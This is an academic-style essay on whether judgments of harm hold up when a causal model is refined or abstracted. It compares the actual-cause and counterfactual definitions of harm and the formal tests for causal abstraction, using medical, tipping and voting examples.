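# Do judgments of harm survive a change in the level of detail of a causal model?

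## Causal models and levels of detail

Whether an action harmed someone is partly a question about causes. When a patient takes a drug and dies, for example, the family may want to know whether the drug left the patient worse off than some alternative would have. Two papers from 2022 define harm using causal models, which are mathematical descriptions of how the features of a situation depend on one another. *Counterfactual harm* gives what Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) call the first formal definition of harm in these terms, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a rival definition. Under both definitions, an event harms someone only relative to a chosen model. Since a modeller can almost always describe the same situation in more detail, we need to know whether a verdict of harm can change when detail is added.

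The question matters to anyone who has to defend such a verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock point out in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) that a lawyer who blames faulty brakes for a crash must be able to justify the model behind the claim, and the opposing lawyer needs to know which objections to it are legitimate. Doctors have a duty to do no harm, and Beckers and colleagues argue that we now need a formal definition of harm for autonomous cars and diagnostic software.

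### One small model

A causal model starts with variables, each with several possible values. Suppose a doctor sees a patient who may have a dangerous infection. Let D = 1 if the patient has the infection and 0 if not, T = 1 if the patient takes the drug and 0 if not, and Y = 1 if the patient is alive a month later and 0 if dead. The background variables are P, which is 1 if the doctor is willing to prescribe the drug, and R, which is 1 if the patient's immune system can clear the infection unaided.

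Equations then describe how some variables depend on others. Here two are enough:

- T = D × P. The patient takes the drug if ill and if the doctor prescribes it.
- Y = 1 − D × (1 − T) × (1 − R). The patient dies only if ill, without the drug and without resistance.

Causation in each equation runs only from the right-hand side to the left, so the drug affects survival, but survival does not affect whether the patient took the drug.

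The values of D, P and R come from outside the model, so these variables are called exogenous, or background, variables. A context is a setting of all the background variables. Given a context, the equations determine T and Y, which are called endogenous variables. Suppose the patient is ill (D = 1), the doctor will not prescribe (P = 0), and the patient has no resistance (R = 0). Then T = 1 × 0 = 0, so the patient does not get the drug, and Y = 1 − 1 × 1 × 1 = 0, so the patient dies.

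An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. Someone could instead pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match. The flame would then no longer depend on the gas level or the igniter, but the meat would still cook according to the flame. In the drug model, the intervention T ← 1 replaces T = D × P with T = 1. In the same context as before, Y is now 1 − 1 × 0 × 1 = 1.

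This last calculation shows that this patient would have lived with the drug. A claim like this, about what would have happened had something been different, is called a counterfactual. The imagined case keeps the context of the actual one, including whatever was particular about this patient. A resistant patient (R = 1) would have lived with or without the drug. The simplest account of harm compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. On that account, the doctor who withheld the drug harmed the patient if R = 0 but not if R = 1.

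According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the modeller has some freedom in choosing the variables but not the equations. The equations describe what interventions would do, and experiments can in principle check them. But there need be no objectively right set of variables. Two people can therefore build different models of the same death without either making a mistake, and their verdicts may not agree.

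### Averages and individual cases

Doctors seldom know the value of a variable like R. A randomised trial shows what share of patients recover with a treatment and what share recover without it. From these shares, doctors can work out the treatment's average effect, but usually not what would have happened to a particular patient under the other option.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the recovery rate is 50% both with and without a treatment. Patient S took the treatment and died. In one model, recovery (Y) depends only on a hidden variable U, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so Y = U and the treatment (T) does nothing. In another model, Y = T × U + (1 − T) × (1 − U), so patients with U = 1 live only if they take the treatment, and patients with U = 0 live only if they do not. Half of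 the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover in this model too, so no trial could distinguish the two models.

Since S took the treatment and died, U must be 0 in either model. If we set T to 0 and keep U at 0, the first model gives Y = 0, so S would have died anyway, while the second gives Y = 1, so S would have lived. The probability that S would have survived untreated is therefore 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, although no amount of trial data could distinguish the two models.

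The example is typical of a much wider class. Bareinboim and colleagues divide causal knowledge into three layers, which they call seeing, doing and imagining, and prove that for almost every causal model, the facts at one layer do not settle every question at the next. Here "almost every" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random has zero probability of being one.

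*Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments* (2026) gives an example with four patients, whose scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 without a treatment and 2, 3, 4 and 5 with it. The average gain is 1, and each patient may have gained exactly one point. But the same scores also fit a case in which the patient who would have scored 1 scores 5, those who would have scored 2 and 3 each gain a point, and the one who would have scored 4 drops to 2. The average gain is still 1, but the treatment has made one patient worse off.

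Richens and colleagues base their case for a counterfactual definition on this gap. They imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover by themselves, so 80% recover in all. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rates are the same, but the first treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, while in their model of the second, 10% of patients die who would have survived without it. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) makes the same point with two groups of patients in which a drug has the same average effect, 0.6, although giving it to one of the groups does harm.

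Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, object to letting such differences guide treatment. They call the approach "dangerously misguided", arguing that it makes decisions depend on outcomes nobody can observe. A doctor choosing for the next patient can follow their advice and compare expected results, but a court looking back at an injury has less room to do so. Halpern and Hitchcock describe the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. Under that test, an act caused an injury only if the injury would not have occurred without it, so the court is already relying on a counterfactual about one case.

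### Ways of refining a model

People routinely describe one system at several levels of detail. A litre of gas contains around 10²² molecules, but an engineer can work with just its temperature and pressure. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) mentions elections, which a political scientist can study voter by voter or in blocs such as midwestern blue-collar workers. Moving from a coarse model to a finer one is called refinement, and the reverse is called abstraction. This section lists what a modeller can change, and the formal conditions under which a coarse model is faithful to a finer one come later.

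The mildest change is to add intermediate variables, such as one between the drug and survival for whether the bacteria have cleared. Often nothing else changes, but sometimes the new variables capture a fact that the coarse model could not express. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Halpern and Hitchcock find that both throws count as causes in a model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering. When they add variables for whose rock hits the bottle, Billy's throw no longer counts.

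A modeller can also add options to an action. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that comes upon a stationary car on a highway and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer's model has two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and doing nothing would have injured Bob far more severely. Bob's model adds a third option, alerting him, and he claims he is a good enough driver to have escaped unhurt. Hitting the fence benefited Bob compared with doing nothing, but harmed him compared with an alert if he is right about his driving skills. Beckers and colleagues use the two models to make the dispute precise, but do not try to settle it.

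Outcomes can also be split more finely. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that most work on counterfactual harm allows only two outcomes, although diseases can get worse without killing anyone. In their hypothetical tuberculosis trial, a sixth of untreated patients die within a year and the rest keep a latent infection. Of the patients who take strong antibiotics, none die, half are cured with side effects, and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, which Sawant and Stensrud rank below latent infection and above death. If the only outcomes are death and survival, the antibiotics harm nobody. On the finer scale, they harm at least a third of patients, because half develop the resistant disease and only a sixth would have died without treatment.

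Splitting a coarse action into different ways of doing it raises a different difficulty. Halpern and Hitchcock define a variable X′ as a refinement of X if each value of X corresponds to some set of values of X′. Their example is a stuck door that opens only to a solid push. A variable with two values, solid push or no solid push, is enough to predict whether the door opens. If a sensitive alarm goes off at any touch, the modeller has to divide "no solid push" into a normal push and no push. Bob's third option, alerting the driver, enlarges the range of the variable rather than refining it, because it corresponds to neither of the manufacturer's two options.

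Treating several finer actions as one causes problems when they have opposite effects. Researchers once ran experiments on how total cholesterol affects heart disease, and the results conflicted. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) attributes the conflict to the use of total cholesterol as a variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and according to the consensus the paper cites, LDL promotes heart disease while HDL protects against it. A diet that raises either one raises the total, so raising total cholesterol can increase or decrease a patient's risk, depending on which kind the diet raises.

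Finally, a modeller can replace chance with hidden variables. A coarse model might contain only the statement that half of treated patients recover. The usual refinement gives each equation an error variable and moves the probability onto that variable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, the error variable stands for all the causes that the model leaves out. The hidden coin U in the case of patient S is an error variable. This refinement is optional, since *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) also allows equations such as Y ∈ {0,1}, which list the values a variable may take without specifying which one it takes.

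### Survive, flip and dissolve

A verdict of harm can meet one of three fates when a coarse model gives way to a finer one.

A judgment of harm survives a change in the level of detail if the finer model yields the same verdict. For example, the doctor who withheld the drug still harmed the patient without resistance when the model includes the clearing of the bacteria as a step between drug and survival. Some methods guarantee that the causal part of a verdict survives. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) presents a technique that looks for a cause in a coarse model and, whenever it finds none, splits one of the coarse states into finer ones and tries again. The paper includes a theorem that any cause the technique finds is also a cause in the full model.

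A judgment of harm flips if the more detailed model gives the opposite verdict. For example, the antibiotics harm nobody when the model distinguishes only death from survival, but they harm at least a third of patients when it uses the six-grade scale.

A judgment of harm dissolves if a more detailed causal model leaves it without a definite answer. "Raising this patient's total cholesterol did harm" is true if the patient ate one diet and false if the patient ate another, and the coarse description leaves out which diet it was.

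A verdict can become indefinite for two different reasons, which call for different remedies. In the cholesterol case, the fine model is sound but the coarse action is ambiguous, so a record of the patient's meals would restore a definite answer. In the case of patient S, the action is clear, but the trial statistics fit two fine models that give opposite answers. A larger trial of the same kind would not decide between them, because both models predict the same statistics.

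## How harm is defined in a causal model

The simplest account of harm, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for a person if that person is better off in the closest possible world without the event than they are as a result of it. Richens and colleagues describe the account as the most widely accepted definition of harm and base their own definition on it.

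Other philosophers think the account fails. Beckers and colleagues quote Ben Bradley, who concluded in 2012 that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it. Bradley considered two problems very serious. The account doesn't distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them, because in both cases the person would have been better off otherwise. It also goes wrong in cases of preemption, such as when Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him anyway. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* counts five serious objections in the literature. Hanna has tried to defend the account against both of Bradley's problems, but a reply also titled *Harm* argues that the defense fails and traces both problems to one shortcoming. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* rejects both the account and its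 main rival and proposes a third.

A causal model avoids at least one problem, the need to find the closest possible world. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. Otherwise he would have sprayed both eyes, although he could also have left Batman alone. If the closest alternative is spraying both eyes, the Joker did Batman no harm, which is hard to believe. In a causal model, the modeller lists the possible actions (spray no eyes, one or two) and the equations give the outcome of each, so nobody has to judge which world is closest. A definition of harm must still specify which alternatives to compare the action with, and the two formal definitions do this differently.

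### Actual-cause harm

Beckers and colleagues start from the view that an event harms someone if it causes a state that is bad for them, which is the main rival to the comparative account. They follow Bontly's (2016) version, in which an event harms a person if it, rather than some contrasting event, causes a state s rather than a state s′, and the person is worse off in s than in s′. Philosophers had usually left "cause" undefined here, but Beckers and colleagues define it with a variant of the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

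Take a causal model and a context. Then X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of φ rather than φ′ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happen.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of endogenous variables such that, if we set X to x′ and hold the variables in W at their actual values, φ′ happens. Here φ′ must be incompatible with φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of X would meet the other conditions by itself.

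X can be one variable or several, and AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. AC2 is the central condition, and if W is empty, it is the but-for test. Otherwise, we can neutralise a backup cause by holding it at its actual value. The set W and the value x′ together form a witness.

To define harm, Beckers and colleagues add utilities to a causal model. The resulting causal utility model has an outcome variable O, a function u that gives each outcome a utility between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and a default utility d in the same range. The utilities need not be those of the person affected. For example, when a parent refuses a child ice cream, we may prefer to use the parent's utilities. The default can also vary with the context, though Beckers and colleagues need only a single number for their examples.

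If the actual outcome is o, then X = x harms a person when, for some alternative x′:

- **H1.** u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default.
- **H2.** Some better outcome o′, with u(o′) > u(o), passes the test above: the event's being x and not x′ is an actual cause of the outcome's being o and not o′.

The event strictly harms the person if it also meets a third condition:

- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would follow from setting X to x′ and holding nothing else fixed.

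Suppose the doctor withholds the drug from an infected patient who has no resistance. Let O be survival, with u = 1 for life and u = 0 for death, and let the default utility d be 1. The patient dies, so H1 holds because 0 < 1. Setting T to 1 would have saved the patient, so H2 holds with W empty, and H3 holds too. The doctor therefore strictly harmed the patient. A resistant patient survives with utility 1, which is not below the default, so H1 fails and the doctor did that patient no harm.

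Without H2, any event that causes an outcome below the default would count as harmful. One of the two reasons Beckers and colleagues give for the extra comparison in H2 is that the default is sometimes out of reach. If surgery can give a patient only temporary relief, a successful operation leaves the patient below the default of full health, but it would be odd to say that the operation harmed the patient.

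The other reason comes from the example of Barney, who has a painful disease. He takes pill A on Monday, skips pill B on Tuesday, and is partially cured. Both pills together would have cured him fully, and without pill A nothing would have helped. Taking pill A caused an outcome below full health, but he would not have been cured at all without it, so H2 fails and pill A did not harm him. By the same conditions, skipping pill B did harm him, because he had already taken pill A and pill B would have completed the cure.

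Harm and strict harm rarely differ. They differ only when the but-for test misses the relevant cause, O has at least three values, and the utilities are in the order u(o″) < u(o) < u(o′). One example is the car that hits a fence to avoid a worse crash, so its manufacturer can admit that the car harmed the passenger and still deny strict harm. Whenever an event causes harm but not strict harm, the alternative would have caused strict harm, so the person who acted can offer that as an excuse.

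### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues stay closer to the comparative account. They compare what happened with what would have happened under one particular alternative, the default action, which they write as ā. Suppose someone took action a in a case with features x, and outcome y followed. The features x, such as a patient's medical history, are facts that the action cannot affect. The harm is then:

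h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every possible outcome y′. The probability term is the chance that the default action would have led to y′, given everything that actually happened. The other term is how much better off the person would have been in that case, or zero if they would have been no better off. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit. For continuous quantities, such as blood pressure, an integral replaces the sum.

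Suppose the default is for the doctor to give the drug, and an untreated patient has died. The patient must have lacked resistance and would certainly have lived with the drug, so the harm is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. If the default were to withhold the drug, the doctor's action would be the same as the default, and the harm would be 0.

To apply the formula before we know the outcome, we weight the harm in each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If 40% of infected patients lack resistance, withholding the drug has an expected harm of 0.4 and an expected benefit of 0.

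Expected harm and benefit are connected by a theorem:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

The gain in expected utility from choosing action a over the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. This follows from the identity max(0, u − v) − max(0, v − u) = u − v, which holds for any two numbers u and v. If u is a person's utility under the action and v is their utility under the default, then averaging over all possible cases turns the left-hand side into expected benefit minus expected harm, and the right-hand side into the difference in expected utility. This last step assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

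The two treatments with equal recovery rates each gain 0.3 over no treatment, but the first has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while the second has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Someone who only maximises expected utility will be indifferent between them, so Richens and colleagues penalise harm separately.

The theorem also connects counterfactual harm to interventionist harm, a definition that critics of counterfactual harm prefer. Interventionist harm, which Sawant and Stensrud contrast with counterfactual harm, compares expected utility across a whole population. A treatment is harmful in this sense if patients do worse on average with it than with the standard treatment. If the standard treatment is the default action, the theorem implies that a treatment does interventionist harm exactly when its expected counterfactual harm exceeds its expected benefit. If the standard is to give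 no treatment, neither of the two treatments would count as harmful.

An action can also affect someone by several routes, and Richens and colleagues allow the person asking about harm to count only some of them. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals $K from him, and Eve gives him $K out of pity. Bob ends up with $1. Had Alice stolen nothing, Eve would have given nothing and Bob would still have had $1, so the total harm is zero. To find the direct harm, we ignore the route through Eve by setting the theft to zero but keeping her gift at $K. Bob would then have had 1 + K dollars, so the direct harm is $K. In general, the person asking chooses which arrows in the causal graph carry the effects of the default action, and all the others carry the values that actually occurred.

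### Golf clubs and tips

In the standard example of Bradley's complaint about failing to benefit, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Let G = 1 if Batman gives the clubs away, let O = 1 if Robin gets them, and let Robin's utility equal O. The only equation is O = G. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the comparative account, Batman harmed him.

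Both formal definitions avoid this result by using a default. Nothing in the story entitles Robin to golf clubs, so under actual-cause harm the default utility is that of having none. H1 then requires 0 < 0, which is false, so there is no harm. Under counterfactual harm, the default action is for Batman to keep the clubs. He kept them, so the harm is zero.

We can reverse the verdict without changing the equation. Beckers and colleagues imagine that Batman is a professional golfer, that Robin has been his caddy for years, and that Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. The default utility is now plausibly 1, so H1 holds and Batman harmed Robin. Richens and colleagues imagine a golf shop clerk who refuses to hand over clubs the customer has paid for. The default action is then to hand them over, so the harm is 1.

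Tipping has the same structure. A diner who leaves no tip keeps money that would otherwise have gone to the waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, Beckers and colleagues take the default utility to be that of receiving a tip, so the diner harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the diner does not harm the waiter. The two cases can have the same variables, equations and utilities, so only the default separates them. Adding a variable for every step between the kitchen and the table would not settle a disagreement about what the waiter is owed.

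### Amounts of harm

Conditions H1 to H3 determine whether there was harm but not how much. Beckers and colleagues argue that the yes-or-no question comes first, and they have also developed a quantitative account. If the actual outcome is o and a contrasting outcome is o′, the harm relative to that contrast is min(d, u(o′)) − u(o), or zero if this is negative. The total harm is the largest such amount over all contrasts that pass the test for causation.

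Suppose a diner's bill is $100, the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and the default is the customary 20%, so d = 0.2. The restaurant accepts only cash tips, and the diner has only $5. A $5 tip does no harm, because the diner could not have done better. A $1 tip does harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If the diner had $30, a $1 tip would do harm of 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19, and any tip of $20 or more would do none.

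When the context is uncertain, we could multiply the harm in each context by its probability and sum the results. Beckers and colleagues think this is sometimes a mistake. In one example, a car driving at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves the risk. If the utility of death is low enough, minimising expected harm favours the slower car, but most buyers want the faster one even when they know the risks. The quantitative account therefore allows a weighting function that can reduce very small probabilities to zero, or increase them where people fear an unfamiliar risk. It can also add a penalty when harm falls disproportionately on an identifiable group.

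The account also allows the default to be a range instead of a single value. If the default is a range of acceptable tips, a tip below it harms the waiter, a tip above it benefits the waiter, and a tip inside it does neither. This breaks the link between harm, benefit and expected utility, because a waiter can gain a few dollars within the range without benefiting in the account's sense. Richens and colleagues see this as a drawback, and one of their complaints about actual-cause harm is that it rules out their harm-benefit theorem.

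They also object to taking the largest harm over all contrasts. Suppose a treatment never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment would. If a patient who died after receiving it would have lived with a different treatment, the maximum is positive and the treatment counts as harmful. Doctors would normally say only that it was less effective for that patient.

### Default utility or default action

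The two groups have argued about defaults. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a standard, reliable drug to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. They think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. But comparing the doctor's action with the default action would imply no harm, because prescribing the standard drug is the obvious default. Their own definition avoids this problem because the default utility need not be the utility of any default action.

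Richens and colleagues reply that using an action as the default only sets a baseline and does not imply moral approval of it. When people ask whether a drug harmed a patient, they usually want a comparison with no treatment, and on that comparison the harm in the allergy case is positive. A question about harm needs a baseline, just as a question about whether a treatment is effective needs something to compare the treatment with.

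In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues answer that a default has little purpose if any action can serve as one. Richens and colleagues set out to determine when an action causes harm, but their answer depends on the choice of default action, and they give no systematic way to choose it. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to the definition that Beckers and colleagues propose. They give no general method for choosing a default utility, and they regard the room for disagreement as an advantage.

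In one case, a default utility and a default action give opposite verdicts. Batman again keeps his golf clubs, but now Eve plans to rob Robin and would not dare if Robin were holding a club. Batman does not know this, and Eve robs Robin. Suppose Robin's utility is 0 if he is robbed, 0.5 if he is safe without clubs, and 1 if he is safe with them. The natural default utility is 0.5. Robin ends up below it and would have reached 1 if Batman had given him the clubs, so by this standard Batman's decision harmed him. If the default action is keeping the clubs, the harm is zero.

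Richens and colleagues regard the first verdict, that Batman harmed Robin, as plainly wrong, because Batman had no duty to give the clubs away and merely failed to benefit Robin. Beckers and colleagues accept the verdict. They consider causing Robin to be without clubs very different from causing him to be robbed, and they argue that saying Batman harmed Robin doesn't imply that Batman is to blame, since forest fires also harm people without being blameworthy. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the word "harm" should imply a moral judgment.

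The choice between a default action and a default utility also affects what a modeller must do when adding detail. A default action is a value of the action variable, so a modeller who divides it into finer actions must choose one of them as the new default. Dividing the action doesn't change a default utility, because that is a point on the utility scale. But if the modeller divides an outcome, each new outcome needs a utility, and some may fall below the default while others stay above it.

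### Who decides what to hold fixed

Both definitions allow some facts to stay at their actual values while the action changes. Under actual-cause harm, we search through every set of variables in the model, and one suitable set is enough. Under counterfactual harm, the modeller holds nothing fixed unless they choose to exclude certain causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this choice gives the modeller "a significant extra degree of freedom to tailor the results", and they want a principled way of making it.

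Richens and colleagues defend the freedom with two stories. In the first, Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1 from him. If she hadn't, Eve, a better thief, would have stolen both dollars. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot save him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two stories have the same equations. If Alice does nothing, Bob gets the worst outcome, 0. If she acts, he gets the middle outcome, 1. If neither woman acted, he would get the best outcome, 2.

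Yet most people, according to the argument, would say that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. Richens and colleagues conclude that we are asking different questions in the two cases. For the theft, we ask about the direct harm, which ignores the effect on Eve and equals 2 − 1 = 1. For the shooting, we ask about the total harm, which is 0 because Bob would otherwise have had 0.

If the default is the utility of the best outcome, then under actual-cause harm Alice harmed Bob in both stories but did not strictly harm him in either. Only a different default could make the verdicts differ. For the shooting, one could argue that a painless death was the best Bob could expect and set the default to the utility of that outcome, in which case H1 fails.

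Searching through every set of variables can also produce implausible judgments of harm. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer does not. The officer does nothing, and the soldier is shot. He would have died whatever the officer did. But under actual-cause harm, we can hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. If the officer then attempts a rescue, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives, so the officer's inaction counts as harming him.

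Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an officer's order only determines which of two soldiers will kill a victim. They acknowledge that intuitions about causation can differ between cases with the same structure, and that many theorists respond by adding norms to the definition of causation. They set the difficulty aside because it is not specific to harm. That is reasonable for a paper defining harm, but it does not change the verdict on the drowning soldier.

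Under the actual-cause definition of harm, the person asking therefore no longer chooses which facts to hold fixed. Whoever builds the model partly makes that choice, because we can hold a fact fixed only if the model has a variable for it. If the modeller leaves out the sharpshooters, we can't hold their actions fixed to show that the officer caused harm.

### Packing the consequences into one variable

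Most actions have many consequences, which Beckers and colleagues combine into a single variable, O. They do not want to consider how one part of an outcome affects another, so they allow interventions only on complete outcomes. This is already abstraction, because it replaces several finer variables with one coarse variable and rules out some interventions that were possible in the fine model.

Richens and colleagues say they are unsure what this restriction means. Beckers and colleagues hold variables fixed in several of their examples, but if the definition applied only to models with a single outcome variable, there would be nothing to hold fixed and no need for the more elaborate test of causation.

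One of those examples shows that how the outcome is represented can change a verdict about harm. A parent must choose which of two children will live. If X = 1, child 1 lives and child 2 dies, and if X = 2, the reverse. Let L₁ and L₂ record whether each child lives. The parent regards losing either child as equally bad, and the default utility is that of both children living. The parent chooses X = 1.

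Beckers and colleagues hold L₁ = 1 fixed, so child 1 still lives, and switch X to 2, so child 2 lives too. This is better than what happened, so the choice strictly harmed the parent. But L₁ is one of the facts that make up the outcome, so we could instead build a model with only X and O, where O records the fate of both children. This model has no L₁ to hold fixed. Switching X to 2 saves child 2 instead of child 1, which leaves the parent's utility unchanged, so H2 fails and there is no harm.

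The verdict flips even though each choice would have the same outcome in one model as in the other. Counterfactual harm does not flip here. If the default action is X = 2 and the asker excludes no routes, the harm is zero in both models, because losing one child is as bad as losing the other.

Beckers and colleagues have a practical reason to simplify models, because deciding whether an event caused harm under their definition is DP-complete. This means that the problem is at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably intractable for large models. In the 2024 version, they suggest that a policymaker facing many variables may want to evaluate harm in a simpler model. This is safe only if simplifying doesn't change the verdict, and in the case of the two children it does. Richens and colleagues note that an exhaustive search is impossible for their drug-dosing model, in which both the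 dose and the outcome vary continuously.

### What each definition takes from the model

AI researchers have used both approaches. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) restates the default-utility definition as a way to express harm in an AI system's safety specification. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes causal from counterfactual accounts of harm and formalises the causal one relative to an AI agent's internal model of the world, so the agent's model determines the level of detail.

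The table lists everything that each definition needs from a model, and so everything that a change in the level of detail could disturb.

| Input | Actual-cause harm (Beckers and colleagues) | Counterfactual harm (Richens and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | The event, the outcome O, and any others that we might hold fixed | The action, its outcomes, and features that the action cannot affect |
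| Value ranges | Every other value of the event is a possible contrast | Only the actual and default actions enter the comparison |
| Equations | Give the outcome of each alternative, with or without other variables held fixed | Give the outcome of the default action in each context |
| Probabilities | Not needed to decide whether there was harm, but needed for expected amounts | Needed over contexts, given what actually happened |
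| Utility | Depends on the outcome alone | Can also depend on the action and the features of the case |
| Default | A level of utility, d | An action or policy, ā |
| Facts held fixed | Any set of variables at their actual values | None, unless the asker excludes some routes |

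## When a coarse causal model is faithful to a finer one

If a coarse model and a fine model lead to opposite judgments of harm, the difference in detail may be responsible, or the coarse model may be wrong. To tell which, we need a test of whether a coarse model is faithful to a finer one.

A coarse model is usually considered faithful if we get the same result whether we intervene in the fine model and then coarsen the outcome, or coarsen the intervention and then carry it out in the coarse model. This test uses an abstraction map τ, which turns each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse model, and a second map ω, which turns fine interventions into coarse ones. A state gives a value to every endogenous variable.

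### Ninety-nine voters

Beckers and Halpern illustrate the test with 99 people voting on a proposition. A campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The fine model has a variable for each advertisement (A₁ and A₂), one for each vote (X₁ to X₉₉, with 1 for yes) and one for the total T. Each voter has a background variable that determines how they would vote under each combination of advertisements. The coarse model keeps the advertisements but replaces the individual votes with G₁, G₂ and G₃, the number of yes votes in three groups of 33, such as older, wealthy voters. It replaces T with T′, which records only whether the proposition passed. The map τ adds up the votes in each group and checks for a majority.

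Suppose that in some context, running only the first advertisement would win 20 votes in the first group, 18 in the second and 10 in the third. The fine model then gives 48 yes votes, which coarsen to those group totals and a defeat. The coarse model's equations give the same totals and the same defeat. If we also make everyone in the third group vote yes, the fine model gives 71 votes and a victory, and so does the coarse model when we set G₃ to 33.

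But suppose we make only voter 3 vote yes. The first group's total still depends on the other 32 people, so no coarse intervention corresponds to this one. Beckers and Halpern therefore begin by allowing interventions only on the advertisements. Lorenz and Tull's *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) works through a version that also allows us to set the group totals. In their coarse model, each group has a single background variable that combines its 33 members' background variables. The coarse model has far fewer endogenous variables, but its context still determines what every total would have been under different advertisements.

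### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues gave the earliest of the five definitions that Beckers and Halpern compare. Each model comes with a probability distribution over contexts and a list of allowed interventions. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if, for every allowed fine intervention i:

τ(Pr_L^i) = Pr_H^ω(i)

L and H stand for the low-level (fine) and high-level (coarse) models. The left side is the distribution over coarse states that we get by intervening in the fine model and then applying τ. The right side is the distribution we get by intervening in the coarse model.

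The map ω must give every allowed coarse intervention at least one fine counterpart, so that someone could carry it out. It must also preserve order, which means that if one fine intervention extends another by setting more variables, the same must hold for their coarse counterparts. To show why order matters, Rubenstein and colleagues use a coarse variable that is the sum of two fine variables, the first of which always equals 1 unless we intervene on it. Setting the second to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting the first to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The second step adds to the first in the fine model, but in the coarse model we would have to undo the first step, because the sum cannot be both 1 and 0.

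Even with these conditions, two unrelated models, such as one of an election and one of a gas grill, can be exact transformations of each other. Beckers and Halpern give each model one context with probability 1 and allow no intervention except doing nothing. They let τ send every state of one model to the state that actually occurs in the other, and do the same in reverse. The equation then holds in both directions, because it only has to hold for contexts with positive probability and for allowed interventions, and here there is just one of each.

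### Uniform transformations and the compatibility equation

To rule out such cases, Beckers and Halpern require the match to hold whatever the probabilities of the contexts. A coarse model is a uniform transformation of a fine one if, for every distribution over fine contexts, some distribution over coarse contexts makes it an exact transformation. This condition holds for the voting example but not for the unrelated models.

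Since the condition covers every distribution, it covers those that put all the probability on a single context u. Each intervention then has a certain result in the fine model, and some coarse context must reproduce the coarse version of all these results. Beckers and Halpern prove that a uniform transformation exists exactly when there is a function τ_U from fine contexts to coarse contexts that satisfies the compatibility equation:

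τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

The equation must hold for every fine context u and every allowed fine intervention i. M_L(u, i) is the state that the fine model reaches in context u after intervention i, and M_H works the same way for the coarse model. Running the fine model and then coarsening its final state must therefore give the same result as coarsening the context and the intervention first and then running the coarse model.

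Two features of the equation matter for harm. It contains no probabilities, so it applies to each individual case, not just to averages. The coarse context τ_U(u) also does not depend on the intervention, so the same coarse context must determine both what happened and what would have happened otherwise.

The modeller can still choose ω freely, so the two models can differ in what causes what. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, two models have the same two variables. We can read X₁ as whether a patient takes a pill and X₂ as whether the patient survives. In the first model, X₂ = X₁, so taking the pill determines whether the patient survives. In the second, X₂ depends only on a background variable, so the pill has no effect. The modeller allows us to set X₁ in the first model, but in the second allows us only to set both variables at once, either both to 0 or both to 1.

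Now let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω match "give the pill" in the first model with "give the pill and make the patient survive" in the second. The matched interventions always give the same results, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other. Yet the models can disagree about harm when a patient is denied the pill and dies. Withholding the pill was harmful in the first model, where it would have saved the patient, but not in the second, where it would have made no difference.

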